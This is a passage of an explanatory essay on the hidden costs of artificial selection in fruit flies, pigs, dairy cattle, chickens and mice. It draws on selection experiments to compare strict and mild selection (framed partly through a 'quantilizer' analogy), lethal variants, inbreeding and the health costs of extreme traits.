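Weber also crossed selected flies with control flies in generation 75 and selected their descendants again. Speed then rose in jumps. Weber concluded from this that the selected flies' chromosomes combined variants from many chromosomes in the original population. A small population would have lost many of those variants by chance before selection could bring them together.

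### What the wind tunnel measured

Later work showed that the flies' true flying speed had changed much less than their apparent speed. *Aerial performance of Drosophila melanogaster from populations selected for upwind flight ability* (Marden, Wolf and Weber, 1997) tracked flies in still air after 160 generations of selection. The top speed, 85 cm per second, was almost the same in the selected and control lines. The selected flies reached it much more often, flew faster on average and kept closer to the horizontal. Selection seemed to have changed the flies' effort more than their ability.

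But flies in still air may have no reason to fly as fast as they can. Walker, Simons and Weber, in *Selection for increased flight performance in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured the strongest wind in which a fly could still take off and move at least 5 cm forward. Selected males could do this in winds 40% stronger than control males could, and selected females in winds 37% stronger than control females could. The selected flies were also 32% heavier. Walker and colleagues suggested that changes in behavior could have contributed to the increase in apparent speed, because the test favored flies that were strongly attracted to the light at the tunnel's upwind end and flies that were less inclined to crouch and wait when the wind blew.

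Wheeler (2013), in *Flying Speed in Drosophila melanogaster Selected for Fast Flight*, then found a problem with the control lines. They had spent about 20 years in culture vials, where strong flight brings no advantage, and now flew worse than flies recently caught in the wild. After about 520 generations of selection, Wheeler filmed all these flies in a tunnel without the bright light. The selected lines averaged 167 to 176 cm per second, and the recently caught lines 120 to 133. Selected males were about 31% faster than wild males, and selected females about 41% faster than wild females. Wheeler attributed the difference mainly to the selected flies' heavier bodies.

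The tunnel was therefore a poor measure of flying speed, and using a large population did not correct that. The experiment is better evidence about hidden costs, because the target trait was performance in the tunnel, which did change enormously through inherited differences in many genes. But some of the change was in behavior, and a stronger attraction to light may do little harm to a fly in a bottle. Selection for a trait that competes with reproduction for energy, such as growth or milk yield, could be more harmful even in a large population.

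Weber's fitness tests also compared the selected flies with the control lines, so any general decline in the controls' health would have hidden a similar decline in the selected flies. Such a decline seems unlikely for fitness in the laboratory, since natural selection kept favoring flies that reproduced well there. But the selected flies might still have done worse than wild flies outdoors.

### More parents under the same rule

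Weber did not run small populations through the same tunnel, so the experiment alone can't show that population size made the difference. Rathie and Nicholas compared two population sizes at the same selection intensity. They selected flies for bristle number for up to 31 generations, keeping 20% in lines with either 50 or 5 pairs of parents.

The 50-pair lines gained almost exactly what the breeder's equation predicted from the original stock throughout the 31 generations. The best 5-pair line was ahead of them at first, but the average 5-pair line soon fell behind the prediction and then stopped improving. If the ratio of effective to actual parents was the same as in Latter and Robertson's unselected lines, the inbreeding coefficient after 31 generations would be about 24% with 50 pairs and more than 90% with five. The comparison shows that using few parents limits progress, but it doesn't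 directly measure the harm, because Rathie and Nicholas report the gain in bristles and not the flies' fitness.

The geneticist Sewall Wright argued that livestock would improve faster if breeders divided them into small lines, let the lines drift apart, and then crossed the best ones. He reasoned that chance could give a small line a good combination of genes that selection in one large population would never assemble. Rathie and Nicholas tested this by dividing some of their 50-pair populations into ten sublines and crossing them about every six generations. By generation 17, the undivided lines had gained 7.0 bristles. Lines in which the experimenters discarded the worst five sublines before each crossing had gained 6.7, and lines in which they kept all ten had gained 5.7. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment showed no advantage from dividing the populations.

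### A larger proportion or more parents?

Breeding from more parents protects fitness. Latter and Robertson applied no selection, the mildest possible rule, to their ten-pair lines, which lost 40% of their competitive fitness in 15 generations. Weber bred from fewer than one fly in twenty for 85 generations and found little or no loss. The stocks and laboratories differed, but one would expect the opposite result if the proportion selected were what mattered. Even three of Latter and Robertson's selected lines lost no more fitness than inbreeding alone would explain.

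Keeping a larger proportion helps mainly by adding more parents, so a minimum for a quantilizer's fraction q would not by itself have protected these flies from inbreeding. A 10% minimum would have ruled out Weber's experiment, where selection did little or no measurable harm, but would have allowed a breeder to keep only ten pairs chosen at random, despite the risk of inbreeding.

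## Harmful genes that selection carries along

Breeding from more parents limits the spread of harmful variants by chance. It protects less well against a harmful variant that raises the target trait, because selection makes that variant more common in a flock of any size. Even a recessive lethal, which kills only animals with two copies, can spread this way if animals with one copy score better on the target trait.

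### How a lethal variant spreads

While the variant is rare, nearly every copy is in a healthy carrier. At a frequency of 1%, only one copy in a hundred is in an animal with two copies, so deaths remove about 1% of the copies per generation. Meanwhile, selection on the target trait can increase the number of copies severalfold.

As the lethal variant spreads, more offspring die from it, which limits how common it can become. *Population structure in artificial selection* (Madalena and Robertson, 1975) reports this limit in fruit flies. If every chosen parent is a carrier, a quarter of the offspring inherit two copies and die, half inherit one, and a quarter inherit none. Two-thirds of the survivors are then carriers, and the variant makes up one-third of the survivors' copies of that gene, which is the most it can reach. At that limit, the breeder loses a quarter of the offspring in every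 generation.

Linkage can also carry along a harmful variant that has no effect on the target trait, until recombination separates it from its useful neighbor.

### What milder selection would change

In the earlier example of a rare variant that adds one standard deviation to the target trait, strict selection made carriers 3.9 times as common in one generation. Mild selection made them 3.1 times as common by the time it had produced the same gain. These increases depend on the share of carriers that pass the cut-off. When the top tenth are selected, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the flock's average but only 0.28 above the carriers' average, so 39% of carriers pass it, compared with 10% of all birds.

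The table also includes a variant with three times the effect, and shows the proportion of offspring that would die in each generation once a variant's frequency had settled, if two copies were lethal. Latter and Robertson calculated this frequency for a breeder who keeps 20% of each generation, and the same method works for other proportions.

| Effect of one copy, in standard deviations | Increase in carriers: top 10%, one generation | Increase in carriers: top 50%, 2.2 generations | Eventual deaths: top 10% | Eventual deaths: top 50% |
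|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.19-fold | 1.18-fold | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3.9-fold | 3.1-fold | 21% | 13% |
| 3 | 9.6-fold | 4.6-fold | 25% | 25% |

At equal gain, milder selection slows the spread of a rare variant most when the variant has a large effect. When the effect is three standard deviations, the increases almost reach the quantilizer bounds of 10 and 4.6. If one bird in 1,000 carries such a variant at the start, more than half of the strict flock carry it after three generations. The mild breeder needs 6.6 generations to make the same gain from the flock's other genes, and by then about 9% of the mild flock carry the variant.

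But the mild flock's advantage is temporary if selection continues. A variant with an effect this large reaches the ceiling under both rules, where a quarter of the offspring die. Milder selection lowers the eventual deaths only when the variant's effect is small enough that deaths stop its spread below the ceiling.

These figures assume that the trait follows a bell curve with the same spread in carriers and other birds, that the breeder selects both sexes by the same rule, and that carriers are as fertile as other birds. They also assume a flock large enough that chance has little effect. The increases apply only while the variant is rare, and the figure of 2.2 generations assumes constant heritability and variance.

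If carriers are less fertile, milder selection helps more, because natural selection has more generations in which to act. If carriers of the variant that adds one standard deviation leave 20% fewer offspring, the variant increases 3.1-fold under the strict rule and 1.9-fold under the mild one for the same gain. Some variants would spread under strict selection but disappear under mild selection. A breeder who keeps half the flock and uses the parents equally can at most double a variant's frequency in a generation, so a variant that reduces carriers' offspring by more than half can't spread, however much weight it adds. If the breeder keeps only a tenth, the reduction would have to exceed 90% to rule out spread.

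Extra generations do little to remove a recessive lethal variant that leaves carriers healthy. If selection doesn't favor it, a variant that starts at a frequency of 1% falls to 0.91% after ten generations and 0.82% after 22.

For linked variants, the extra generations can matter more. If recombination separates a harmful variant from its useful neighbor in 5% of eggs and sperm, about 60% of the useful copies are still attached to the harmful variant after ten generations, and about 32% after 22. If recombination separates them only 1% of the time, about 90% are still attached after ten generations and 80% after 22. Milder selection therefore helps, for the same gain, mainly when the two variants are some distance apart.

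### Fruit flies selected for bristle number

Latter and Robertson selected two lines of fruit flies for more bristles on the abdomen and two for fewer, keeping the most extreme 20% of each sex. These lines had ten pairs, as did the unselected controls, so comparing them removes most of the effect of inbreeding. The table gives the competitive index, which started at 3.93.

| Line | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 |
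|---|---|---|---|
| More bristles, line 1 | 2.63 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| More bristles, line 2 | 2.91 | 3.22 | 1.86 |
| Fewer bristles, line 1 | 2.09 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Fewer bristles, line 2 | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0 (infertile) |
| Average of unselected controls | 3.50 | 3.14 | 2.37 |

Compared with the controls, selection reduced competitive fitness by about 28% after five generations, 57% after ten and 76% after twenty. Latter and Robertson calculated these figures by averaging the lines' shares of the offspring in the competition bottles, then converting the average to an index. Calculating an index for each line and then averaging gives smaller losses of 47% at generation 10 and 63% at generation 20. The selected lines were probably somewhat more inbred than the controls, but if inbreeding reduced fitness at the same rate as in the controls, this would explain only about five percentage points of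 the loss.

The second line selected for more bristles moved about six phenotypic standard deviations in twenty generations, and inbreeding alone could account for its loss of fitness. But natural selection had strongly opposed its progress in the first three generations. When Latter and Robertson relaxed artificial selection at that point, the line lost 2.5 of the 4.3 bristles it had gained. They concluded that a harmful variant had begun to spread because it was linked to genes that raised bristle number, and that the line had then lost it. Recombination had probably separated the variant from those genes.

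In the first line selected for fewer bristles, 19 of the 50 third chromosomes sampled at generation 10 (38%) carried the same recessive lethal. This frequency is within sampling error of the one-third ceiling. Latter and Robertson calculated from it that a single copy must have reduced the bristle count by more than two, or about 0.8 of the line's standard deviation at the time.

The lethal explains little of this line's poor performance in the competition test. Since no one chose parents by bristle number during the test, the lethal would have reduced the index by at most 6%, but the index was 83% below that of the controls. After ten generations of relaxed selection, the index had nearly doubled, from 0.54 to 1.05. By then the lethal's frequency should have fallen to about 8%, but the line had regained only 1.3 of the 12.5 bristles it had lost under selection. Much of the index's recovery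 must therefore have come from a decline in other harmful variants that hardly affected bristle number. Linkage is the most likely reason that selection had made them common.

The other lines also kept most of their change in bristle number after selection stopped, if selection had lasted at least five generations. After three generations of selection and 11 without it, the four lines retained 41% to 99% of the change. After five generations of selection and nine without, they retained 66% to 77%, and after ten of each, 87% to 93%. By generation 10, many of the gene variants that caused the change had probably replaced the alternatives within a line, so natural selection had no other version to favor.

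The lines therefore lost little of their gain when selection paused at generation 10. All four selected lines had higher competitive indexes after the pause, though only the line with the lethal variant improved by a statistically significant amount. Both control lines tested over the same period declined. Harmful variants can become rarer again during such a pause if they have not yet reached every animal. Once they have, they are permanent unless the breeder brings in new stock.

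Latter and Robertson did not select abdominal bristles at a milder intensity, so we can't tell how much milder selection would have reduced the losses of 28%, 57% and 76%. They did keep 40% of flies instead of 20% in four lines selected for bristles on the side of the thorax. By generation 15, the two lines selected upward had moved more than five standard deviations and were about as fit as the controls. The two selected downward had moved less than three, and by generation 25 they were only about half as fit as the controls.

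They also selected four lines for wing length, keeping 20%. After ten generations, the long-winged lines were about half as fit as the controls and the short-winged lines about a tenth as fit. One short-winged line probably carried a variant that makes females sterile, at a frequency of around 70%. For all three traits, downward selection was more harmful than upward selection even though the proportion selected was the same, so that proportion was a poor guide to the harm.

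### Lethals in larger populations

Madalena and Robertson's experiment shows that a lethal gene can become common in a fairly large population too. They selected fruit flies for fewer bristles on the side of the thorax, choosing 20% of the flies in every line as parents. One large line had 80 parents per generation, and eight small lines had ten each. The same lethal gene turned up in the large line and one small line, and later in several lines descended from crosses. Its frequency averaged 33% in the lines where it occurred.

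Carriers of this lethal had about 1.5 phenotypic standard deviations fewer bristles than other flies in the same line. Madalena and Robertson found no sign that recombination separated the lethality from the reduction in bristles, so a single gene probably caused both. They also screened about 100 chromosomes from the original stock without finding the lethal, which suggests it had been rare.

Starting a line with more parents can even make it more likely to include such a variant. If the variant's frequency in the original stock is 0.5%, ten founders include at least one copy about 10% of the time, and eighty founders about 55% of the time. A large population protects against harmful variants spreading by chance, but not against the spread of one that selection favors.

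The lethal also helped others to spread. Three more lethals appeared on the same chromosome, and two of them had average frequencies of 16% and 22% despite having no detectable effect on bristles. Once every chosen parent carries the main lethal, natural selection can't act against another lethal very close to it. Any fly that the second lethal kills has either two copies of the main lethal, so it would have died anyway, or none, so the breeder would have rejected it.

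Even a breeder interested only in the target trait is worse off, because the lethal gene weakens selection on every other gene. At the ceiling, a third of the surviving flies lack the lethal gene, and the breeder rejects them all. Keeping 20% of the flies then means keeping 30% of the carriers, so the selection intensity on the other genes falls from 1.40 to about 1.16.

Yoo (1980), in *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations*, continued selection for much longer, for 86 to 89 generations. Yoo bred six lines of fruit flies from 50 pairs each, keeping the 20% with the most abdominal bristles. The average gain was more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations, 51 times the first generation's gain. But most lines had become highly variable, and they quickly lost much of the gain once selection stopped.

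Yoo tested the second and third chromosomes for lethals three times. Ten lethals were present at frequencies of about 5% or more at generations 14 to 16, but only one appeared again in later tests. Ten others appeared at generations 37 to 44, and the five most frequent were still there at generation 79, along with 15 that were presumably new. Most of the important later ones had probably arisen by mutation during the experiment. Some had large effects on bristle number, but not always large enough to explain how common the lethals had become.

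New mutations weaken the case for selecting slowly. Milder selection favors each harmful mutation less strongly, but it takes more generations to reach the same gain and keeps more parents in each generation, so more harmful mutations may arise along the way.

Frankham and colleagues identified the six lines with lethal genes by similar signs: high variability, a large loss of bristles when selection stopped, and a large response when they reversed it. Weber's wind-tunnel flies, by contrast, kept nearly all their gain when selection stopped, although Weber had selected more strictly than Yoo. The target traits and population sizes both differed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

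### The halothane gene in pigs

Livestock breeders have had the same trouble with variants that help carriers. *Balancing selection at a premature stop mutation in the myostatin gene* describes one that causes leg weakness in pigs with two copies. A better-known example, the "halothane gene", is a variant of *RYR1*, which codes for a calcium channel in muscle. Under stress, the altered channel releases too much calcium, and the pig's muscles overheat, sometimes fatally. The anesthetic halothane triggers the same reaction in pigs with two copies.

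The variant also makes carcasses leaner. According to *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production*, breeders used boars of the muscular Pietrain breed to reduce back fat and increase lean yield, which brought the variant into commercial breeds. The meat also often became pale, soft and watery.

If breeders had selected less strictly for leanness, the variant would have spread more slowly. But for the same gain in leanness, milder selection would probably have had only a modest benefit, because the variant itself made pigs leaner and the Pietrain boars brought in many copies at once. The large advantage of milder selection in the earlier calculation applies only to a rare variant.

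A DNA test offered a more direct solution. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* cites an early finding that half of the pigs arriving dead or dying at packing plants carried at least one copy of the variant. By 2006, after breeders had begun to use the test, about 5% of dead pigs and those unable to walk carried it. The two figures cover slightly different groups of animals, but *Pig Genome Editing for Agriculture* also credits genetic testing with making the variant rarer. A 2021 review, *Is Magnesium Supplementation an Effective Nutritional Method to Reduce Stress*, describes the variant as bred out of commercial herds.

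The DNA test works so well because it identifies carriers. *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* reports that the variant has a frequency of 21% in the Krškopolje, a local breed, probably because of crossing with German Landrace pigs. At that frequency, about 4% of pigs have two copies and 33% have one. A breeder who exposed every pig to halothane and rejected those that reacted would find only the 4%, and would need about 95 generations to bring the variant down to 1%. With a DNA test, the breeder could eliminate it in one generation by breeding only from the 62% of pigs without a copy, but would also lose the leanness that the variant brings.

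A test for one variant does not protect against others. Many pigs with normal *RYR1* genes still react to halothane, and a defect in the gene for dystrophin, a muscle protein, causes a similar stress syndrome.

### One bull and half a million lost calves

A harmful variant can also spread across a breed because one admired animal carries it. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters, according to *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health*. He carried one copy of a recessive lethal variant in the gene *APAF1*, which embryos need in order to develop. If he had been the only source of the variant, about 8,000 daughters and 125,000 granddaughters would have been carriers.

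The harm appeared only when Chief's descendants mated with one another, because a cow loses an embryo with two copies of the variant between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* gives an estimate of 525,000 such losses worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of $420 million. The variant didn't have to improve milk production to spread, because breeders valued Chief's other genes and artificial insemination passed it on with them.

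Limiting the use of each bull would have helped here. Suppose a breeder has 1,000 young bulls, each carrying a different recessive lethal that none of the cows carry. If the breeder uses the best ten equally, each lethal reaches a frequency of 2.5% among the calves. When those calves mate at random, about one in 160 of their offspring dies. If the breeder uses the best hundred equally, the calves carry ten times as many lethals, but each is a tenth as common, and one in 1,600 offspring dies.

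The milder rule reduces the deaths by 90% after the same amount of time. It also lowers the selection intensity among bulls from 2.67 to 1.76, so if all the selection is on bulls, the same gain takes about 1.5 times as many generations. If deaths build up in proportion to the number of generations, the milder rule reduces them by about 85% for the same gain. These reductions depend on using the hundred bulls equally.

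Researchers first identified the problem as HH1, a stretch of chromosome associated with lower conception rates and more stillbirths, and later traced it to *APAF1*. Breeders can now test for the variant, as *Allele Frequency of APAF1 Mutation in Holstein Cattle in Brazil* describes. They can prevent the deaths immediately, without giving up the carriers' good genes, by never mating two carriers. They can also make the variant rarer by rejecting carrier bulls. Natural selection would be far slower, taking about 40 generations to halve the variant's frequency if 5% of cattle were carriers.

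A harmful variant can persist even when a test for it exists. *Distribution of Recessive Genetic Defect Carriers in Holstein Friesian Cattle* reports that, among genotyped Polish Holsteins, 5.4% of cows and 6.7% of bulls carried another harmful stretch of chromosome, HH5. If two copies are lethal and these animals mated at random, HH5 would cause about one pregnancy in 1,100 to fail.

Once a harmful variant is known, testing for it works better than limiting each bull's share of the calves, because testing can prevent nearly all of the harm while giving up little of the gain. But breeders had no test when Chief's semen became popular. A limit would have reduced the damage from the start, even though no one knew which bull carried a lethal variant.

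## Costs that grow once a trait leaves its healthy range

A limit on each bull's calves would have worked because the lethal variant was separate from the genes that breeders valued. Other harm comes from the target trait itself. A chicken can become too heavy for its legs whichever genes made it heavy, so testing for one harmful variant doesn't prevent this harm. The harm may be slight while the trait is near its original average and increase steeply as the trait moves further from it.

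### A limited supply of resources

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) reviewed more than 100 reports on meat birds, pigs and dairy cattle in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. They explained the side effects with resource allocation theory, which Goddard and Beilharz proposed in 1977. In this theory, reproductive fitness is the product of several components, such as litter size and the number of litters. These components share a limited supply of resources with growth, repair and fighting infection.

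Suppose a sow has ten units to divide between litter size and number of litters, and each grows in proportion to the units it receives.

| Units for litter size | Units for number of litters | Product | Loss from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 4% |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 16% |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 36% |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 64% |

Moving d units away from the even split lowers the product from 25 to 25 − d². The first unit reduces the product by 4%, and the fourth reduces it by another 28% of its original value. Natural selection tends to keep wild animals near the top of this curve, where it is almost flat, so a breeder who starts with them sees little harm at first.

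Rauw and colleagues expected animals to divert resources first from traits outside the breeding goal, which leaves less in reserve for unexpected demands. They cite experiments that compared turkeys selected for weight at 16 weeks with a randomly bred control line. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of the heavy turkeys died, compared with 1.6% of the controls. When researchers deliberately infected birds with *Pasteurella multocida*, 72.1% of the heavy turkeys and 43.6% of the controls died. Before the outbreak, the two flocks might have looked equally healthy.

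These results fit the theory, but we would also see them if some genes both raised weight and weakened immunity, without any competition for feed. Rauw and colleagues themselves called for research into the quantities involved.

### Can better feed and housing lift the limit?

Farm animals don't have to search for food or escape predators, and a farmer can give them richer feed and cleaner housing. If this raises the sow's supply from 10 units to 12, she can put eight into litter size and still have four for further litters instead of two. The product of the two amounts then doubles from 16 to 32.

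Rauw and colleagues accepted this point but thought the remedy limited and costly. If the breeder responds to the richer feed by increasing litter size until it takes ten units, the sow again has only two left. The animals also come to depend on their special conditions. When farmers move high-yielding Western dairy breeds to the tropics, for example, heat, disease and poor feed prevent the cows from combining high yields with good health and fertility.

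Some limits on growth are in the animal's body. Huber (2024), in *Welfare in farm animals from an animal-centred point of view*, describes how a meat chick grows from 40 g to 4 kg in eight weeks, while the blood its heart pumps each minute increases from 8 ml to 800 ml. In fast-growing birds, the heart and lungs are small for the body they supply, and the lung arteries stretch too little to carry the extra flow. The blood then picks up too little oxygen, and the right side of the heart thickens from pumping against high pressure. More feed would worsen the problem by making the bird grow faster.

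Huber concludes that feeding and management cannot correct the mismatch. That seems too strong, because feeding birds less slows their growth and reduces several disorders. But it also sacrifices some of the growth that breeders selected for.

### The case for a stopping point

In the two invented flocks, the strict breeder still keeps the top 10% and the mild breeder the top half, but this time the percentage of health lost equals the square of the weight gained in kilograms.

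| Rule and time | Weight gained | Health lost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, 10 generations | 7.0 kg | 49% |
| Mild, 10 generations | 3.2 kg | 10% |
| Mild, 22 generations | 7.0 kg | 49% |
| Strict, about 5 generations | 3.2 kg | 10% |

After the same number of generations, the mild rule has made less than half the gain and done about a fifth of the harm, so it looks even better than it did when harm rose in proportion to weight. At equal gain, it has no advantage, because the harm depends on how much the flock's weight has changed, not on how many generations the change took.

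Stopping early avoids a larger share of the harm when each added kilogram does more harm than the last. A breeder who stops at half the gain would avoid half the harm if harm rose in proportion to the weight gained, but avoids three-quarters of it in this example because harm rises with the square of the gain. The best stopping point depends on how the breeder values weight against health. At a gain of x kilograms, further weight reduces health by 2x percentage points per kilogram, so a breeder who values a kilogram as much as seven points of health should stop at 3.5 kg, whatever the selection intensity.

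A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of each new flock keeps raising the average, whatever the value of q. To stop the increase, the breeder needs a rule about the trait itself, such as choosing parents close to a target weight once the flock reaches it.

Mild selection still gives a breeder more chances to notice when costs start rising faster. Rauw and colleagues also cite an argument that populations need time to adapt to the changes selection causes. If natural selection can strengthen hearts and legs while the birds get heavier, a slow program would produce healthier birds at the same weight. Testing this would require lines bred to the same weight at different speeds. The populations below were each bred in only one way, but they do show how costs change as selection moves a trait further.

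### Chickens selected for high and low weight

In 1957, researchers in Virginia crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens and began selecting one line for high weight at 56 days and another for low weight. *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* (Yang, Zan and colleagues, 2020) gives the average weights of the males.

| Generation | High line | Low line |
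|---|---|---|
| Founders | 878 g | 878 g |
| 41 | 1,684 g | 241 g |
| 50 | 1,811 g | 165 g |
| 53 | 1,712 g | 134 g |

By generation 50, the high line had moved by 7.6 times the founders' phenotypic standard deviation and the low line by 5.8 times. This change came from moderate selection. From generation 26, the researchers chose 14 males and 56 females per line from about 150 to 250 chicks. With 200 chicks, half of them male, the average selection intensity would be about the same as keeping the best 30% of each sex.

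Both lines developed problems. Rauw and colleagues report that 17.1% of the high-line hens' eggs were defective, with double yolks or soft or missing shells, compared with 2.4% in the low line. The high-line birds also seem to have lost the ability to feel full. When experimenters damaged the part of the brain that limits appetite, low-line hens became obese but high-line hens did not change, which suggests that selection had already disabled that part of their brains. On the day after hatching, experimenters could force-feed low-line chicks two and a half times what they ate voluntarily, but high-line chicks were already eating all they could hold.

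Lillie, Honaker and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation*, explain that the low line's weight leveled off from about generation 35 because some birds ate too little and hens below 1,000 g could not start laying. This cost is closer to a sudden jump than a gradual increase, since a hen just above the threshold can become a parent but one below it leaves no offspring, however well she scores on the target trait.

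The high line had no such barrier and was still gaining weight at generation 55, despite its defective eggs, so continued progress in the target trait did not indicate good health. The high line also moved further from the founders than the low line had when it leveled off, so how far a trait can safely move may depend on the direction.

Inbreeding probably contributed to the problems. Effective population sizes of about 32 in the high line and 38 in the low line imply inbreeding coefficients of around 50% in both after 50 generations. But because the two lines were about equally inbred, inbreeding is unlikely to explain why one laid seven times as many defective eggs as the other.

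At generation 44, the researchers started relaxed sublines, which they bred at random. After nine generations, males in the relaxed high line weighed 1,456 g, 15% less than males in the line still under selection. They were also lighter than the high line's males had been at generation 41, so missing nine generations of selection gains doesn't explain the whole difference. In the relaxed low line, males weighed 204 g, compared with 134 g under continued selection.

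Yang and colleagues looked for genes behind this reversal and found 11 chromosome regions where variants common in the selected lines had become rarer in the relaxed ones. In one region, a set of variants that lowers weight had a frequency of 98% in the selected low line but 16% in the relaxed one. The region contains a gene that may help birds taste sourness, so the variants might have reduced appetite. At least some of the variants in the 11 regions probably became rarer through natural selection because they harmed health or fertility. But each relaxed generation had only 40 parents, so some changes could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also did not measure whether the relaxed birds became healthier.

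If the researchers had kept the best half of the chicks, the lines would have needed about 72 generations to change as much as they did in 50. After 50 generations, the high-line birds would have been lighter, and probably healthier, than they actually were. But once the lines had changed by the same amount, a hen under 1,000 g would still have been unable to lay.

### Mice selected for size or litter size

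Researchers at Dummerstorf in Germany have run the longest selection experiment in mice. They created a founding stock in 1969 by crossing four inbred and four outbred strains, then selected separate lines for litter size, body weight, protein content and running distance. *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse* (Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the lines after more than 140 generations. Each selected line had at least 60 breeding pairs for most of that time, and the researchers also kept a larger unselected control line.

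The DU6 line, selected for weight at six weeks, is the most useful for judging a milder limit because its selection rule was already very mild. For most of the experiment, the researchers ranked litters by the weight of two randomly chosen males and took parents from the best 45% to 90% of litters, so a rule requiring them to keep at least 40% would have changed nothing.

By generation 180, DU6 male mice weighed 90 g at six weeks, while controls weighed 35 g. Müller-Eigner, Sanz-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary intervention improves health metrics and life expectancy*, found that DU6 males had a median lifespan of 325 days, compared with 645 days for controls. The DU6 mice had more than three times the normal insulin level, and five of six examined at about 25 weeks had scar tissue in their hearts. An earlier study, *Lifelong Obesity in a Polygenic Mouse Model*, had suggested that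 their obesity was less harmful because it did not lead to diabetes. The 2022 study also found that the mice's poor glucose control disappeared with age, but by then they had other serious problems.

Müller-Eigner and colleagues crossed DU6 mice with controls and got males of intermediate weight, with a median lifespan of 543.5 days. If lifespan fell in a straight line as weight rose, a male halfway between the DU6 and control weights would live about 485 days. The hybrids lived about 100 days less than the controls, and the DU6 males almost 220 days less than the hybrids, so lifespan seems to fall faster at higher weights. But crossing also removes inbreeding depression, so the hybrids might have lived longer whatever they weighed.

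Selection for weight also reduced fertility, but a breeder who counted only the pups in first litters would have seen almost no harm. Langhammer, Wytrwat and colleagues (2021), in *Two mouse lines selected for large litter size display different lifetime fecundities*, report that 63% of DU6 pairs produced a litter after two weeks together, compared with 96% of control pairs. Over a lifetime of breeding, DU6 females had 18 pups and controls had 62. The true difference is larger, because the researchers chose only females that had already given birth once. Yet DU6 first litters were close to normal size, averaging 11.1 pups compared with 11.6 for controls, according to Jahnel, Langhammer and Reinsch (2026) in *A random regression model for total litter weight in mice*.

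The two lines selected for large litters turned out very differently, although the researchers bred both from the same stock by the same rule and both now average about 21 pups in a first litter. Females of the first line, FL1, had 86 pups in a lifetime, far more than controls, and kept breeding until almost the same age as controls. Langhammer and colleagues found no obvious health problems in them. Females of the second line, FL2, had only 53 pups and stopped breeding at an average age of 269 days, compared with 393 days for controls.

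In the resource example, a sow with larger litters has fewer of them. FL2 fits this pattern, but FL1's litters nearly doubled in size while their number fell only from 5.8 to 5.3. Unlimited feed may have allowed FL1 to increase its total supply of resources, but FL2 had the same feed, so the difference must lie in which genes each line happened to accumulate. The distance a trait has moved is therefore an imperfect guide to the decline in other traits, because two lines can reach the same point with very different losses.

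Larger litters usually contain smaller pups, and the selection rule may explain why this expected cost never appeared. According to *Dampened HPG axis activity and altered ovarian gene transcription*, the researchers included the litter's total weight in the score they used to choose FL2's parents, to avoid small, weak pups. Jahnel and colleagues report an average birth weight of 1.80 g in FL1 and 1.84 g in FL2, almost the same as the controls' 1.81 g. For most of the experiment, though, the researchers bred each female only once, so selection did not take account of later litters, where FL2's cost appeared.

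Palma-Vera and colleagues write that every selected line except DU6 has developed without obvious harm to health or longevity. That is hard to reconcile with the protein line, which consists of giant but lean mice. Its females left Langhammer and colleagues' breeding trial at an average age of 267 days, about half of them because of illness or death.

Inbreeding alone can't explain these differences. All the selected lines have lost much of their genetic variation, partly because the researchers restarted them from a few litters during a move to a new building. But the two litter-size lines have the least variation left, and one of them, FL1, is the healthiest of the selected lines in the breeding trial.

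### Meat chickens since the 1950s

Riber and Wurtz (2024) report in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* that the growth of broilers, chickens raised for meat, increased by more than 400% between 1957 and 2005. Fast-growing strains now gain over 60 g a day and reach slaughter weight in less than six weeks. Most of this change is genetic. Rauw and colleagues cite a comparison of a 1991 commercial strain with a randomly bred line from 1957 that attributed 85% to 90% of the increase in weight to selection and the rest to better conditions.

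In the same comparison, 9.7% of the 1991 commercial birds died by 42 days, against 2.2% of the 1957 line. Most of the later deaths among the commercial birds were sudden deaths or resulted from leg problems or ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen). Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which a mass of cartilage in the leg fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the 1957 line. The two lines came from different stocks, so they may have differed in leg health before selection began.

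Ascites is an example of a cost with a threshold. It was once a disease of chickens at high altitude, where the air contains less oxygen. From about 1980 it also appeared in broilers near sea level, as faster growth raised the birds' need for oxygen. Huber cites a worldwide incidence of 4.7%, and up to 20% in some flocks. Breeders who extrapolated from lowland flocks of the 1960s would not have predicted the disease.

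### Slower-growing strains under the same conditions

Breeding companies also sell slower-growing strains, typically gaining 35 to 50 g a day. Comparing them with fast strains tests the effect of stopping earlier, not of milder selection, because the strains differ in how far growth has moved. Riber and Wurtz collected many such comparisons, including these three.

| Strains compared | Daily growth | Problem measured | Faster birds | Slower birds |
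|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fast breeds and JA757 | 63 g and 46 g | Obvious lameness | 27–39% | 10% |
| Ross 308 and Rowan Ranger, at six weeks | Over 60 g and about 50 g | Gait defects | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Ross 308 and slow strains on Danish farms | 63 g and at most 35 g | Gait defects | 36.2% | 9.8% |

The Danish farms kept the slow strains under organic conditions, so housing may account for part of that difference. The first comparison, *Slow and steady wins the race*, avoids this problem because Dixon kept all four breeds in similar housing. The slower breed grew for 14 more days, until it reached a similar weight. It still walked better and had fewer burns on its legs from wet litter. But fast growth did not affect every breed equally, since one of the three fast breeds had about as few deaths and lameness culls as the slower one.

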